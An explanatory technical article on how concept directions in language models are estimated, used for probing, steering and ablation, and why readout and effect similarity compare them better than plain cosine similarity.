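# Geometric similarity and functional equivalence of concept directions in language models

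## Concept directions and what is done with them

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers use to detect a concept in text or to push the model's output toward that concept. Researchers have published such vectors for sentiment, truthfulness, formality, the refusal of harmful requests and many other concepts. The vector for a given concept tends to vary with the estimation method and the dataset. To judge whether two vectors for the same concept are interchangeable, researchers usually measure the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine alone is a poor guide, because two nearly perpendicular vectors can give the same detection scores or the same change in behaviour, and two nearly parallel ones can have different effects.

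### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in this model). Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each position separately.

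Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in terms of a residual stream: a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on the vector x at a given position as two additions:

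x̃ = x + Attn(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn also takes the vectors at earlier positions as input. Both steps add their output to x, so the residual stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

An activation, written h, is this vector at one layer and one token position. A 32-layer model produces 640 activations for a 20-token prompt, one per layer and position. A direction that works at one layer and position may not work at another.

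At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. (This account leaves out the normalisation steps, which rescale the vector along the way.)

### How researchers estimate a direction

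The simplest estimate is the mean difference. For formality, one runs the model on formal texts and on informal texts, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | formal) − mean(h | informal)

Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions for refusal by taking the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this separately for every layer and for each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour. Because the published direction was selected for these effects, another team using slightly different validation prompts could end up with a direction from a different layer.

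*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for concept detection and steering, compares the mean difference with several alternatives, including the logistic-regression probe. A probe is a linear classifier that scores an activation h by taking its dot product with a weight vector w. Training adjusts w until the sigmoid of w·h, a number between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. Unlike the mean difference, which depends only on the two averages, the probe's weights also depend on how the examples scatter around them.

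Another option is the first principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Wu and colleagues compute it from the positive examples only, after subtracting their average. The largest variation among formal texts may reflect topic or length rather than formality. A principal component also has no natural sign, since v and −v capture the same variance, so someone has to decide which direction is "formal" before steering with it.

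To find a gradient-optimised steering vector, one adds a trainable vector to the model's activations and adjusts it by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, until the model assigns high probability to a set of responses that express the concept. This objective does not directly use the statistics of the activations.

The last method uses the unembedding matrix instead of activations. It takes two tokens that differ in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", and subtracts the row for "king" from the row for "queen". At the final layer, the dot product of this difference with h is exactly the logit of "queen" minus the logit of "king", which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Kiho Park and colleagues built a theory of linear representation on such differences. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*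 (2025) restates it: a vector represents a binary concept if the difference for every such word pair is a positive multiple of that vector. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, caution that the proofs cover only the final layer and do not justify claims about intermediate layers.

### Reading, steering and ablation

Reading a concept means computing the score w·h and, if a yes-or-no answer is needed, comparing it with a threshold. Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so multiplying w by a positive number or adding a constant to every score does not change it. Because a text has many tokens,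 researchers must also choose which tokens to score. Wu and colleagues take the highest score over all tokens, while Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, read only the last token and found that this separated their classes better.

Steering adds a vector to the activation during the forward pass and lets the remaining layers run on the result:

h′ = h + αv

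The number α sets the strength, and the dose is the length of the added vector, |α| times the length of v. When v is a mean difference, α = 1 moves the average of the negative group onto the average of the positive group. Arditi and colleagues used this dose at a single layer and at all token positions. Raw values of α are hard to compare across models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so they scale each added vector to the length of the activation it modifies.

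A larger dose generally affects more than the target concept. Sadeghi and Becker measure this side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without steering on neutral sentences. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They evaluate every steering vector at the same average divergence. This fixed allowance of change on unrelated text is a side-effect budget, and it prevents a vector from looking better merely because it is applied more strongly.

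Directional ablation takes something away. For a direction r of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·r)r

removes from h its component along r and leaves everything perpendicular to r untouched. Arditi and colleagues apply it after every block, at all layers and all token positions, because a later block could otherwise write the component back.

As a two-dimensional example, let h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 1 gives (2.6, 1.8), whose score is 3. Ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0. Doubling the length of r would double the change steering makes to h. Ablation normalises r first, so its original length has no effect. Its sign has no effect either, because removing the component along −r is the same operation as removing it along r.

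One vector often serves several of these purposes. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, uses a single mean difference per layer to induce refusal, to remove it, and to measure how closely a question's activation aligns with that vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that practices like this leave unclear what the vector is. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at full length, where length matters, and ablate its normalised version, where only the line through the origin matters. Both interventions work, but Yao and colleagues consider the combined claim of one refusal direction stronger than either result supports. The best probe can also differ from the best steering vector, as it did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

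### What a cosine compares

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It divides out the vectors' lengths, so two steering vectors with a cosine of 1 can still change a model's activations by very different amounts at the same α.

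The angle between two concept directions also does not depend on the model's activations. A disagreement between two probes counts the same whether the data vary a lot or very little along the dimension where the probes differ, even though it barely changes any score when the data vary little. The angle does not depend on the later layers either, so any part of a steering vector that has no effect on what those layers compute still counts in full.

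Even the angle between two directions depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A rotation preserves cosines, but stretching an axis does not. Yao and colleagues stress that a cosine presupposes a fixed notion of length and angle, which neither a mean difference nor a linear readout needs. If the activations are re-expressed so that all values on one axis double, a mean difference or steering vector also doubles on that axis, but a probe's weight there must halve to keep its scores the same. A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, but the cosine between them changes even though the probe's scores and the model's outputs do not.

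Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine between two independent random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.2 is about thirteen times that, so it is very unlikely to arise by chance. But it still corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, and only 4 per cent of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

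### Two vectors for formality

If two laboratories each publish a "formality" vector for the same layer of the same model, and the cosine similarity between the vectors is 0.2, have they found the same thing?

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) estimated a formality vector in two ways from the same 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, once as a mean difference and once as a first principal component. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.198 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.144 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then steered each model with each vector and used a separate classifier to grade the formality of the outputs. The average grades for the two vectors differed by 0.23 standard deviations in Llama and 0.14 in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat differences below 0.2 as negligible, a threshold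 that the Qwen result meets and the Llama result narrowly misses. A small difference would also appear if neither vector had much effect, so the comparison also needs to include each vector's effect relative to no steering.

The two laboratories may define formality differently. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location in the model, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. Their example is gender, which one group studied through word pairs like "king" and "queen" and another through sentences about nurses that invite a stereotype. A formality vector from business letters and one from polite chat replies could differ for the same reason.

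What someone needs to know about the two vectors depends on how they will use them. Suppose a company already uses the first laboratory's vector to monitor customer e-mails. It can safely switch to the second laboratory's vector if the two rank the same activations in nearly the same order. If it wants to use the first vector on chat transcripts, it needs to check whether that vector still separates formal from informal text there. The company does not need to know whether either vector would steer the model.

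Findings about two concept vectors can be combined only if the vectors share the effect in question. One laboratory might report that its formality vector makes the model refuse more often, and another that its own formality vector weakens after fine-tuning. Unless the second vector also increases refusal, these findings do not show that fine-tuning weakens a cause of refusal. Whether two vectors appear equivalent can also depend on the operation used to compare them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 11 geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Steering with them produces much the same trade-off between justified and excessive refusal, but ablation reveals that several refusal components remain. Directions found with a single method can also differ in angle but have similar steering effects. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering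 Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed mean differences from seven types of prompt for each target behaviour, and the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

The most demanding use of a concept direction is to claim that a model represents a concept, such as formality, along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this claim assumes a unique causal direction, and that successful steering cannot show uniqueness if other vectors steer equally well. If two laboratories' vectors make the output equally formal, both laboratories can say that their vectors steer formality, but not yet that the model represents formality along either one.

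## Why two directions can differ in angle and agree in effect, or the reverse

The plain cosine between two directions does not account for how a model's activations vary or how its later layers respond to a change. Adding a matrix between the two vectors in the cosine formula can account for either one. For probes, this is the covariance matrix of the activations, and for steering vectors, it is a matrix built from derivatives of the later layers. When the matrix weights some dimensions much more than others, two directions can have a low cosine but similar effects, or a high cosine but different effects.

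### Readout similarity

Suppose one runs two probes, with weight vectors u and v, on the same set of activations. Each activation h then has two scores, u·h and v·h. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate of h on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The variances of the two scores are uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv, and their covariance is uᵀΣv. (The superscript T turns a column vector into a row, so uᵀv is the dot product u·v.) Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the scores, which is the readout similarity:

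readout similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

A readout similarity of 1 means that one probe's scores equal the other's times a positive number, plus a constant. The two probes then rank all examples in the same order and have the same AUROC for any label. The formula reduces to the plain cosine when Σ is the identity matrix, meaning every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate.

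For any other Σ, orthogonal weight vectors can give correlated scores. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, a paper on image classifiers, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) proved that in three or more dimensions, a linear classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept even when the classifier's weight vector is orthogonal to the concept's vector.

The covariance of real activations is very far from the identity. In the data behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the activations had an effective dimensionality below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A plain cosine there mostly compares components that have almost no influence on any score.

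In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on one dataset and applied them to another. They then tested how well the resulting AUROC could be predicted from each probe's similarity to a probe trained on the second dataset. Across eight combinations of model, layer and concept domain, a linear fit on readout similarity always explained at least 93 per cent of the variance in AUROC, while a linear fit on plain cosine explained between 6 and 72 per cent. Ignoring the correlations between coordinates, by keeping only the diagonal of Σ, reduced the variance explained by readout similarity on general language benchmarks from 94 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

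The relationship requires a good reference probe, because readout similarity measures whether two probes agree, and two poor probes can agree perfectly. With a mean difference as the reference, the share explained fell from 98 to 79 per cent on the truthfulness datasets.

### Effect similarity

A steering vector v, added with a small strength α, changes some later quantity o, such as the model's logits. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of o with respect to the activation. It has one row for each number in o and one column for each of the d coordinates. To a first approximation the change in o is αJv. The effect similarity of two steering vectors is the cosine between the changes they cause:

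effect similarity(u, v) = (Ju)·(Jv) / (‖Ju‖ ‖Jv‖) = uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), with G = JᵀJ

This is the readout similarity formula with G in place of Σ, and it also reduces to the plain cosine when G is the identity. Because it is a cosine, it does not measure the size of the effects, so one has to compare ‖Ju‖ with ‖Jv‖ separately.

Geometers call G a pullback metric because it takes a distance defined on outputs and applies it to the activations that produce them. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) argue in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that steering should use such a metric. Two activations that produce the same output distribution are behaviourally equivalent, however far apart they are in activation space.

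G depends heavily on which outputs are measured. Oozeer and colleagues study, among other tasks, arithmetic on the days of the week, tracking the probability of each day and a combined probability for everything else. These eight probabilities sum to 1. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) notes that for outputs of this type, the rank of J is at most one less than the number of outcomes, which is 7 here. In Llama-3.1-8B, that leaves a subspace of at least 4,089 dimensions where a small step has no first-order effect on the eight probabilities. Many of these steps would still change the logits of other words. Two steering vectors can therefore have an effect similarity of 1 for weekdays and a much lower one for the full vocabulary.

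G also changes from layer to layer, because J covers all the computation between the steered layer and the output. *FishBack* (2026) compared two metrics for steering at earlier layers, one carried back through the Jacobian and the other taken unchanged from the output layer. Across three models and ten layers, steering with the carried-back metric changed unrelated outputs less every time, although the difference was not statistically significant in Llama-3-8B. The unchanged metric was not reliably better than the Euclidean metric, which treats all dimensions equally. At the deepest layer tested in Qwen3-8B, the carried-back and Euclidean metrics performed about the same, so the plain cosine may be a reasonable guide near the end of a model.

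J is specific to one activation, so to make a claim about many prompts, one can average G over them. The approximation αJv holds only for small α. Venkatesh and Kurapath, who use the same linearisation, give its error as order α².

### The data null space and the downstream null space

A vector n belongs to the data null space if Σn = 0. The score n·h is then the same for every activation in the dataset, so adding n to a probe shifts all its scores by a constant and doesn't change their ranking. A vector n belongs to the downstream null space if Jn = 0. Adding it to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged to first order.

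The directions along which activations vary in a dataset span a different space from the directions that affect later computation. The first space depends on the texts in the dataset, and the second on the weights of the later layers. Steering along a direction may therefore have a large effect even if no text in the dataset varies along it, and activations may vary widely along a direction that has no effect on later layers.

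Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, separate the two cases with stricter definitions. They call a direction "causally disconnected" if setting the activation's component along it to any value leaves the output unchanged, and "dormant" if swapping in values from other inputs in the dataset makes almost no difference to the output but some other value would. A dormant direction typically lies in or near the data null space and outside the downstream null space.

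Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof that many steering vectors are equivalent concerns the null space of J, but they estimated the size of that space from how activations vary over 200 prompts. They counted 59 directions with appreciable variance at Llama's middle layer and described the rest as having no measurable effect on the logits. This method measures the data null space, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that the two spaces are the same.

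The paper's logit measurements suggest that the spaces do not coincide. Steering Llama with the formality vector moved the next-token logits by a distance of 119, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moved them by a further 64. For truthfulness in Qwen, the steering vector moved the logits by 113 and the orthogonal vector moved them by 118. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average 98.6 per cent of its squared length outside any given 59 dimensions. If the orthogonal vectors were random, as in the paper's other tests, they lay almost entirely in the supposedly inert region and still moved the logits substantially.

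### An example with four coordinates

A model with a four-dimensional activation is enough to produce every kind of mismatch. Let the label y be +1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, in equal numbers. Coordinates 1 and 2 both equal y. Coordinate 3 is 0 for every text. Coordinate 4 is random noise, unrelated to the label, with a standard normal distribution. The model has a single output:

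output = h₁ + h₂ + 10h₃

The Jacobian is therefore the row (1, 1, 10, 0). The vector e₁ is (1, 0, 0, 0), e₂ is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The following table compares e₁ with five alternatives. The last column gives the change in the output from adding each vector at α = 1.

| Vector | Plain cosine with e₁ | Readout similarity with e₁ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
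| e₁ + 3e₃ | 0.32 | 1 | 31 |
| e₁ + 3e₄ | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| e₁ − 0.1e₃ | 0.995 | 1 | 0 |
| e₁ − 0.2e₃ | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

The vectors e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular but have the same effect in both uses, because the activation contains two copies of the label and the output depends equally on each. Their difference, e₁ − e₂, is the only direction in both null spaces.

As probes, e₁ and e₁ + 3e₃ give identical scores, since h₃ is always 0. As steering vectors, e₁ moves the output by 1 and e₁ + 3e₃ moves it by 31. Part of that gap is due to length, but e₁ + 3e₃ still moves the output by 9.8 when scaled to length 1. The effect similarity of the two is 1 because the output is a single number and both vectors push it the same way, so the difference appears only in the sizes of the effects.

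As steering vectors, e₁ and e₁ + 3e₄ have the same effect, because h₄ does not enter the output. They differ as probes, because e₁ + 3e₄ adds noise with three times the spread of h₄ to every score. Ying and colleagues derived formulas that translate this difference into detection performance. The formulas apply when the classes are balanced, the scores within each class follow a normal distribution, and the best possible probe separates the classes almost perfectly. If s is the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class, a probe's readout similarity to the best probe is s/√(4 + s²) and its AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For e₁ + 3e₄, s is 2/3, which gives a readout similarity of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with an AUROC of 1 for e₁.

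The last two rows contain nearly parallel vectors with different effects. In e₁ − 0.1e₃, the e₃ component contributes −0.1 × 10 = −1 to the output, which exactly cancels the effect of e₁. Doubling that component reverses the effect, although the vector is still only 11 degrees from e₁. Neither change shows up in any probe score.

Nearly parallel probes can give very different readouts if they differ along a coordinate with large variance. For example, if h₄ had a standard deviation of 100, e₁ and e₁ + 0.1e₄ would have a plain cosine of 0.995 but a readout similarity of 0.10.

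A null space can also disappear when the data change. Suppose a company's e-mails never vary along coordinate 3, but its chat transcripts do, with a standard deviation of 1 and no relation to the label. Then e₁ and e₁ + 3e₃ are the same probe on the e-mails but have a readout similarity of 0.32 on the transcripts.

### Vectors that both read and write

Activation patching uses the same vector as a probe and as a steering vector. Patching from input A into input B along a unit vector v means measuring how far the two activations differ along v and adding that amount of v to B's activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) writes the effect on a linear output as the product (wᵀv)(vᵀΔ), where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the output's gradient. The factor vᵀΔ is the difference measured along v, and wᵀv is the effect of adding v.

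Patching along two orthogonal directions can change the output by the same amount. This can happen when one of them combines a component that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with a component that affects the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this with a three-coordinate network. For an input x, the activation h is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal passes through h₃, because h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ has a strong effect but is always 0. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is orthogonal to e₃. If a new input exceeds the old one by δ, the projection onto v increases by δ/√2, entirely because of h₁. Patching along v adds that much of v to the old activation, which raises h₂ by δ/2 and the output by δ. Patching along e₃ also raises the output by δ.

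Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, where the correct next word is "Mary". They searched for a direction in the hidden activations of one feed-forward block that would encode the order of the two names. These activations have 3,072 coordinates, and the block's output matrix maps them to 768, so the matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions that have no effect on later computation. Patching along the direction they found cut the correct name's logit lead over the other name by 47 per cent. Patching along only the part of the direction in the null space had no effect, and patching along only the remainder cut the lead by 13.5 per cent. Replacing the block's entire hidden activation, which rules out an effect from combining the two parts, increased the lead by 8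 per cent. This is good evidence that the direction's effect depended on combining two parts, neither of which has much effect alone.

### How far angle and function can diverge

The matrix's condition number κ limits how far either similarity can differ from the plain cosine. For a matrix like Σ or G, κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which equals the ratio of the greatest to the least weight the matrix gives any unit vector.

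Two dimensions are enough to find the extremes. Let u = (a, b) and v = (a, −b), with a² + b² = 1, so that their plain cosine is c = a² − b². Suppose the matrix gives weight 1 to the first axis, which the two vectors share, and weight κ to the second, on which they differ. Their similarity under the matrix is

(a² − κb²) / (a² + κb²) = (1 − κt²) / (1 + κt²), where t² = b²/a² = (1 − c)/(1 + c)

If the heavy weight falls on the shared axis instead, the similarity is (κ − t²)/(κ + t²). Lin and Sinnamon (2012), in *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, proved that these two values are the limits for any pair of vectors with plain cosine c, in any number of dimensions. (Their κ refers to a matrix A with AᵀA equal to the matrix here, so it is the square root of the κ in these formulas.)

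For orthogonal vectors, c = 0 and t² = 1, so the limits become ±(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). This special case is Wielandt's inequality, from 1953. With κ = 100, two perpendicular vectors can have a similarity as high as 99/101, or about 0.98. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) reach this value under a matrix with weight 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second.

The table gives the lowest and highest similarity for several plain cosines.

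| Plain cosine | κ = 10 | κ = 100 | κ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.82 to 0.82 | −0.98 to 0.98 | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.74 to 0.88 | −0.97 to 0.99 | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.00 | about 0 to 1.00 | −0.98 to 1.00 |
| 0.995 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.00 | −0.92 to 1.00 |

A cosine of 0.98 gives t² = 1/99. For κ = 100, κt² is about 1 and the lower limit is about 0. For κ = 10,000, κt² is about 101 and the limit is −0.98, so two vectors 11 degrees apart can have almost opposite effects. In general, a similarity of 0 becomes possible once κ reaches (1 + c)/(1 − c). At κ = 100, the two formality vectors with a cosine of 0.2 could have nearly identical or nearly opposite effects.

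If the matrix has a null space, its smallest eigenvalue is 0 and κ is infinite. Any plain cosine strictly between −1 and 1 is then compatible with any similarity from −1 to 1. A covariance matrix with fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 is close to this case. Oozeer and colleagues and *Manifold Steering* both add a small multiple of the identity, εI, to G, which gives every direction a weight of at least ε. This makes κ finite, but its value then depends largely on the chosen ε. If ε is very large, the similarity is nearly equal to the plain cosine.

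The limits describe the worst case, and typical pairs may be far from them. Lin and Sinnamon showed that two vectors reach the lower limit exactly when, after both are scaled to length 1, their difference lies along a direction of greatest weight and their sum along a direction of least weight. A small random difference spreads over all d dimensions, so it carries only average weight, while a steering vector selected for its strong effect probably carries more than average. Random estimation error should therefore have a limited influence on that effect. An optimiser that adjusts a vector to change the output need not spread its changes evenly, and it may well find the heavily weighted directions.

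### Why the cosine depends on the coordinates

Doubling all the values on one axis changes cosines but not what the model computes. This is a special case of re-expressing activations as h̃ = Ah for some invertible matrix A. A steering vector v then becomes Av, and a probe's weight vector w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. Neither formula preserves cosines unless A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

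In the four-coordinate example, suppose we measure h₃ in units a tenth of the size. Its values become ten times as large, and the output becomes h₁ + h₂ + h̃₃. The steering vector e₁ + 3e₃ becomes (1, 0, 30, 0), and its cosine with e₁ falls from 0.32 to 0.03. The probe e₁ + 3e₃ becomes (1, 0, 0.3, 0), and its cosine with e₁ rises to 0.96. The steering vectors still move the output by 1 and 31, and the probes still rank all the examples identically. For any two vectors that are not multiples of each other, and any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, some choice of A gives the pair that cosine.

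Readout and effect similarity stay the same under a change of coordinates A. Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the extra factors cancel against those in the transformed probe weights. G becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹GA⁻¹, and its extra factors cancel against those in the transformed steering vectors. The readout formula contains Σ, whereas the better-known Mahalanobis distance between data points contains its inverse, because, as Ying and colleagues point out, probe weights and data points transform in inverse ways.

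The cancellation works only if each vector transforms by its own formula. A mean difference transforms like a steering vector, but using it as a probe means treating it as a set of weights. Yao and colleagues show that one cannot treat the two kinds of object as the same without additional structure, such as a chosen inner product. Computing v·h with a mean difference v implicitly chooses the plain dot product in the current coordinates, and the same procedure may rank the examples differently in stretched coordinates.

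One could object that transformers do have preferred coordinates, at least up to rotation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rotations are compatible with this step once the gains are absorbed into the next weight matrix. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains stay in place and differ across coordinates, the only compatible changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Stretching an axis would change the length that RMSNorm computes, so the result would no longer be a transformer of the standard form.

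*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) proposes that a measurement can count as a property of a model's function only if it stays the same under every reparameterization that preserves that function. The cosine between two residual-stream vectors meets this requirement in RMSNorm models. But meeting this necessary condition does not make the cosine informative about function. For example, the cosine between e₁ and e₁ − 0.1e₃ is 0.995 under any rotation, yet only one of the two vectors moves the output.

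*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) takes the broader view that all invertible linear changes of coordinates are legitimate, so a cosine always depends on the coordinates chosen. It cites work by Steck and colleagues on matrix factorisation, the technique behind many recommender systems. Those models have no normalisation step to fix the scale, so arbitrarily rescaling their latent dimensions changes the cosines but not the predictions.

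Researchers also rescale language models' activations, for example by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. If one laboratory does this and another does not, the cosine between their probes' weight vectors compares numbers in different units. Dividing each of the first laboratory's weights by the standard deviation of the corresponding coordinate puts both probes in the coordinates of the residual stream.

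## Choosing between agreement in reading and agreement in steering

Researchers comparing two concept directions first need to decide whether the directions should agree as probes or as steering vectors. The vector that best detects a concept often steers toward it poorly, and a vector that steers well can be nearly useless for detection. If one laboratory publishes a probe and another publishes a steering vector, a low cosine similarity between them is weak evidence that the laboratories studied different concepts, because a probe and a steering vector can differ even when they are derived from the same examples and labels.

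### Filters and patterns

A probe's weights pick up coordinates that change with the concept, and they also subtract noise from the score. A coordinate that carries no information about the concept can therefore receive a large weight if its noise is correlated with the noise in a coordinate that does. Stefan Haufe and colleagues (2014) made this point about brain imaging. They called the weights a "filter" and the way measurements change with the concept a "pattern".

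For a probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one activation coordinate and the probe's score.

The pattern of the best probe turns out to be the mean difference. Write Δμ for the mean difference and Σ_W for the within-class covariance, which describes how examples of the same class scatter around their average. If both classes are normally distributed with the same Σ_W, no score separates them better than the Fisher discriminant, w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. The overall covariance also includes the gap between the classes, so Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of positive examples. Multiplying out gives the identity that Sadeghi and Becker use to explain why probing and steering can favour different vectors:

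Σw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The bracket is a positive number, so Σw points along Δμ.

A two-coordinate example shows the difference. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0), each coordinate has a within-class variance of 1, and the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.9. The discriminant is then proportional to (1, −0.9). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so subtracting 0.9 times its value leaves the class averages 1 apart while cancelling most of the noise in the first coordinate. The within-class variance of the score falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. The class averages are therefore 2.29 standard deviations apart, compared with 1 for the mean difference, and the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

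The cosine between the probe and the mean difference is 1/√1.81 = 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. With balanced classes, their readout similarity is only 0.59. The probe's pattern is (1.25 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.44, 0), which is parallel to the mean difference, as the identity implies.

Adding the mean difference, (1, 0), as a steering vector moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. A step along the probe's direction, (1, −0.9), also lowers the second coordinate, whose average is the same in both classes. This moves the two coordinates in opposite directions, though they nearly always move together in the data. Relative to the within-class noise, a step of length 1 is 3.2 standard deviations long in the probe's direction and 2.3 in the direction of the mean difference.

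Which vector steers better depends on the later layers. If they respond only to the first coordinate, a step along the probe has 74 per cent of the effect of an equally long step along the mean difference. If they compute h₁ − 0.9h₂, cancelling the noise as the probe does, the step along the probe has 1.35 times the effect. We can't tell from the activation statistics which vector steers better, so we have to steer the model and measure the effect.

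The identity helps when comparing a probe with a steering vector. Multiplying the probe's weights by Σ turns them into a pattern, which transforms like a steering vector when the coordinates change, so the cosine then compares two objects of the same kind. Park and colleagues' causal inner product is another way to relate probes and steering vectors. However, the pattern matches the mean difference exactly only for the unregularised discriminant, and trained probes usually involve some regularisation.

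The filter (the discriminant) is parallel to the pattern (Δμ) when the noise along Δμ is uncorrelated with the noise in every perpendicular direction. In the example, setting the correlation to 0 makes both vectors (1, 0).

### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

Earlier experiments had compared a trained probe with the mean difference as two fixed candidates. Sadeghi and Becker instead built a continuous family of unit vectors that runs from one kind of direction to the other:

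w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

When λ is very large, λI outweighs Σ_W and the result is the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the correction for correlated noise grows. In the two-coordinate example, the family looks like this.

| λ | Direction | Cosine with the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 10 | (11, −0.9) | 0.997 | 0.78 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 |

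The best λ here is 0 because the example gives the covariance exactly. In a language model, one has to estimate Σ_W across thousands of dimensions from fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimate has no inverse and the smallest values of λ no longer approximate the discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, to compare models whose activations differ greatly in scale.

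The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false reference answers, and the sentiment data came from 2,000 Yelp reviews. Each direction was used first as a probe on held-out texts and then as a steering vector at the same layer. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the difference in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

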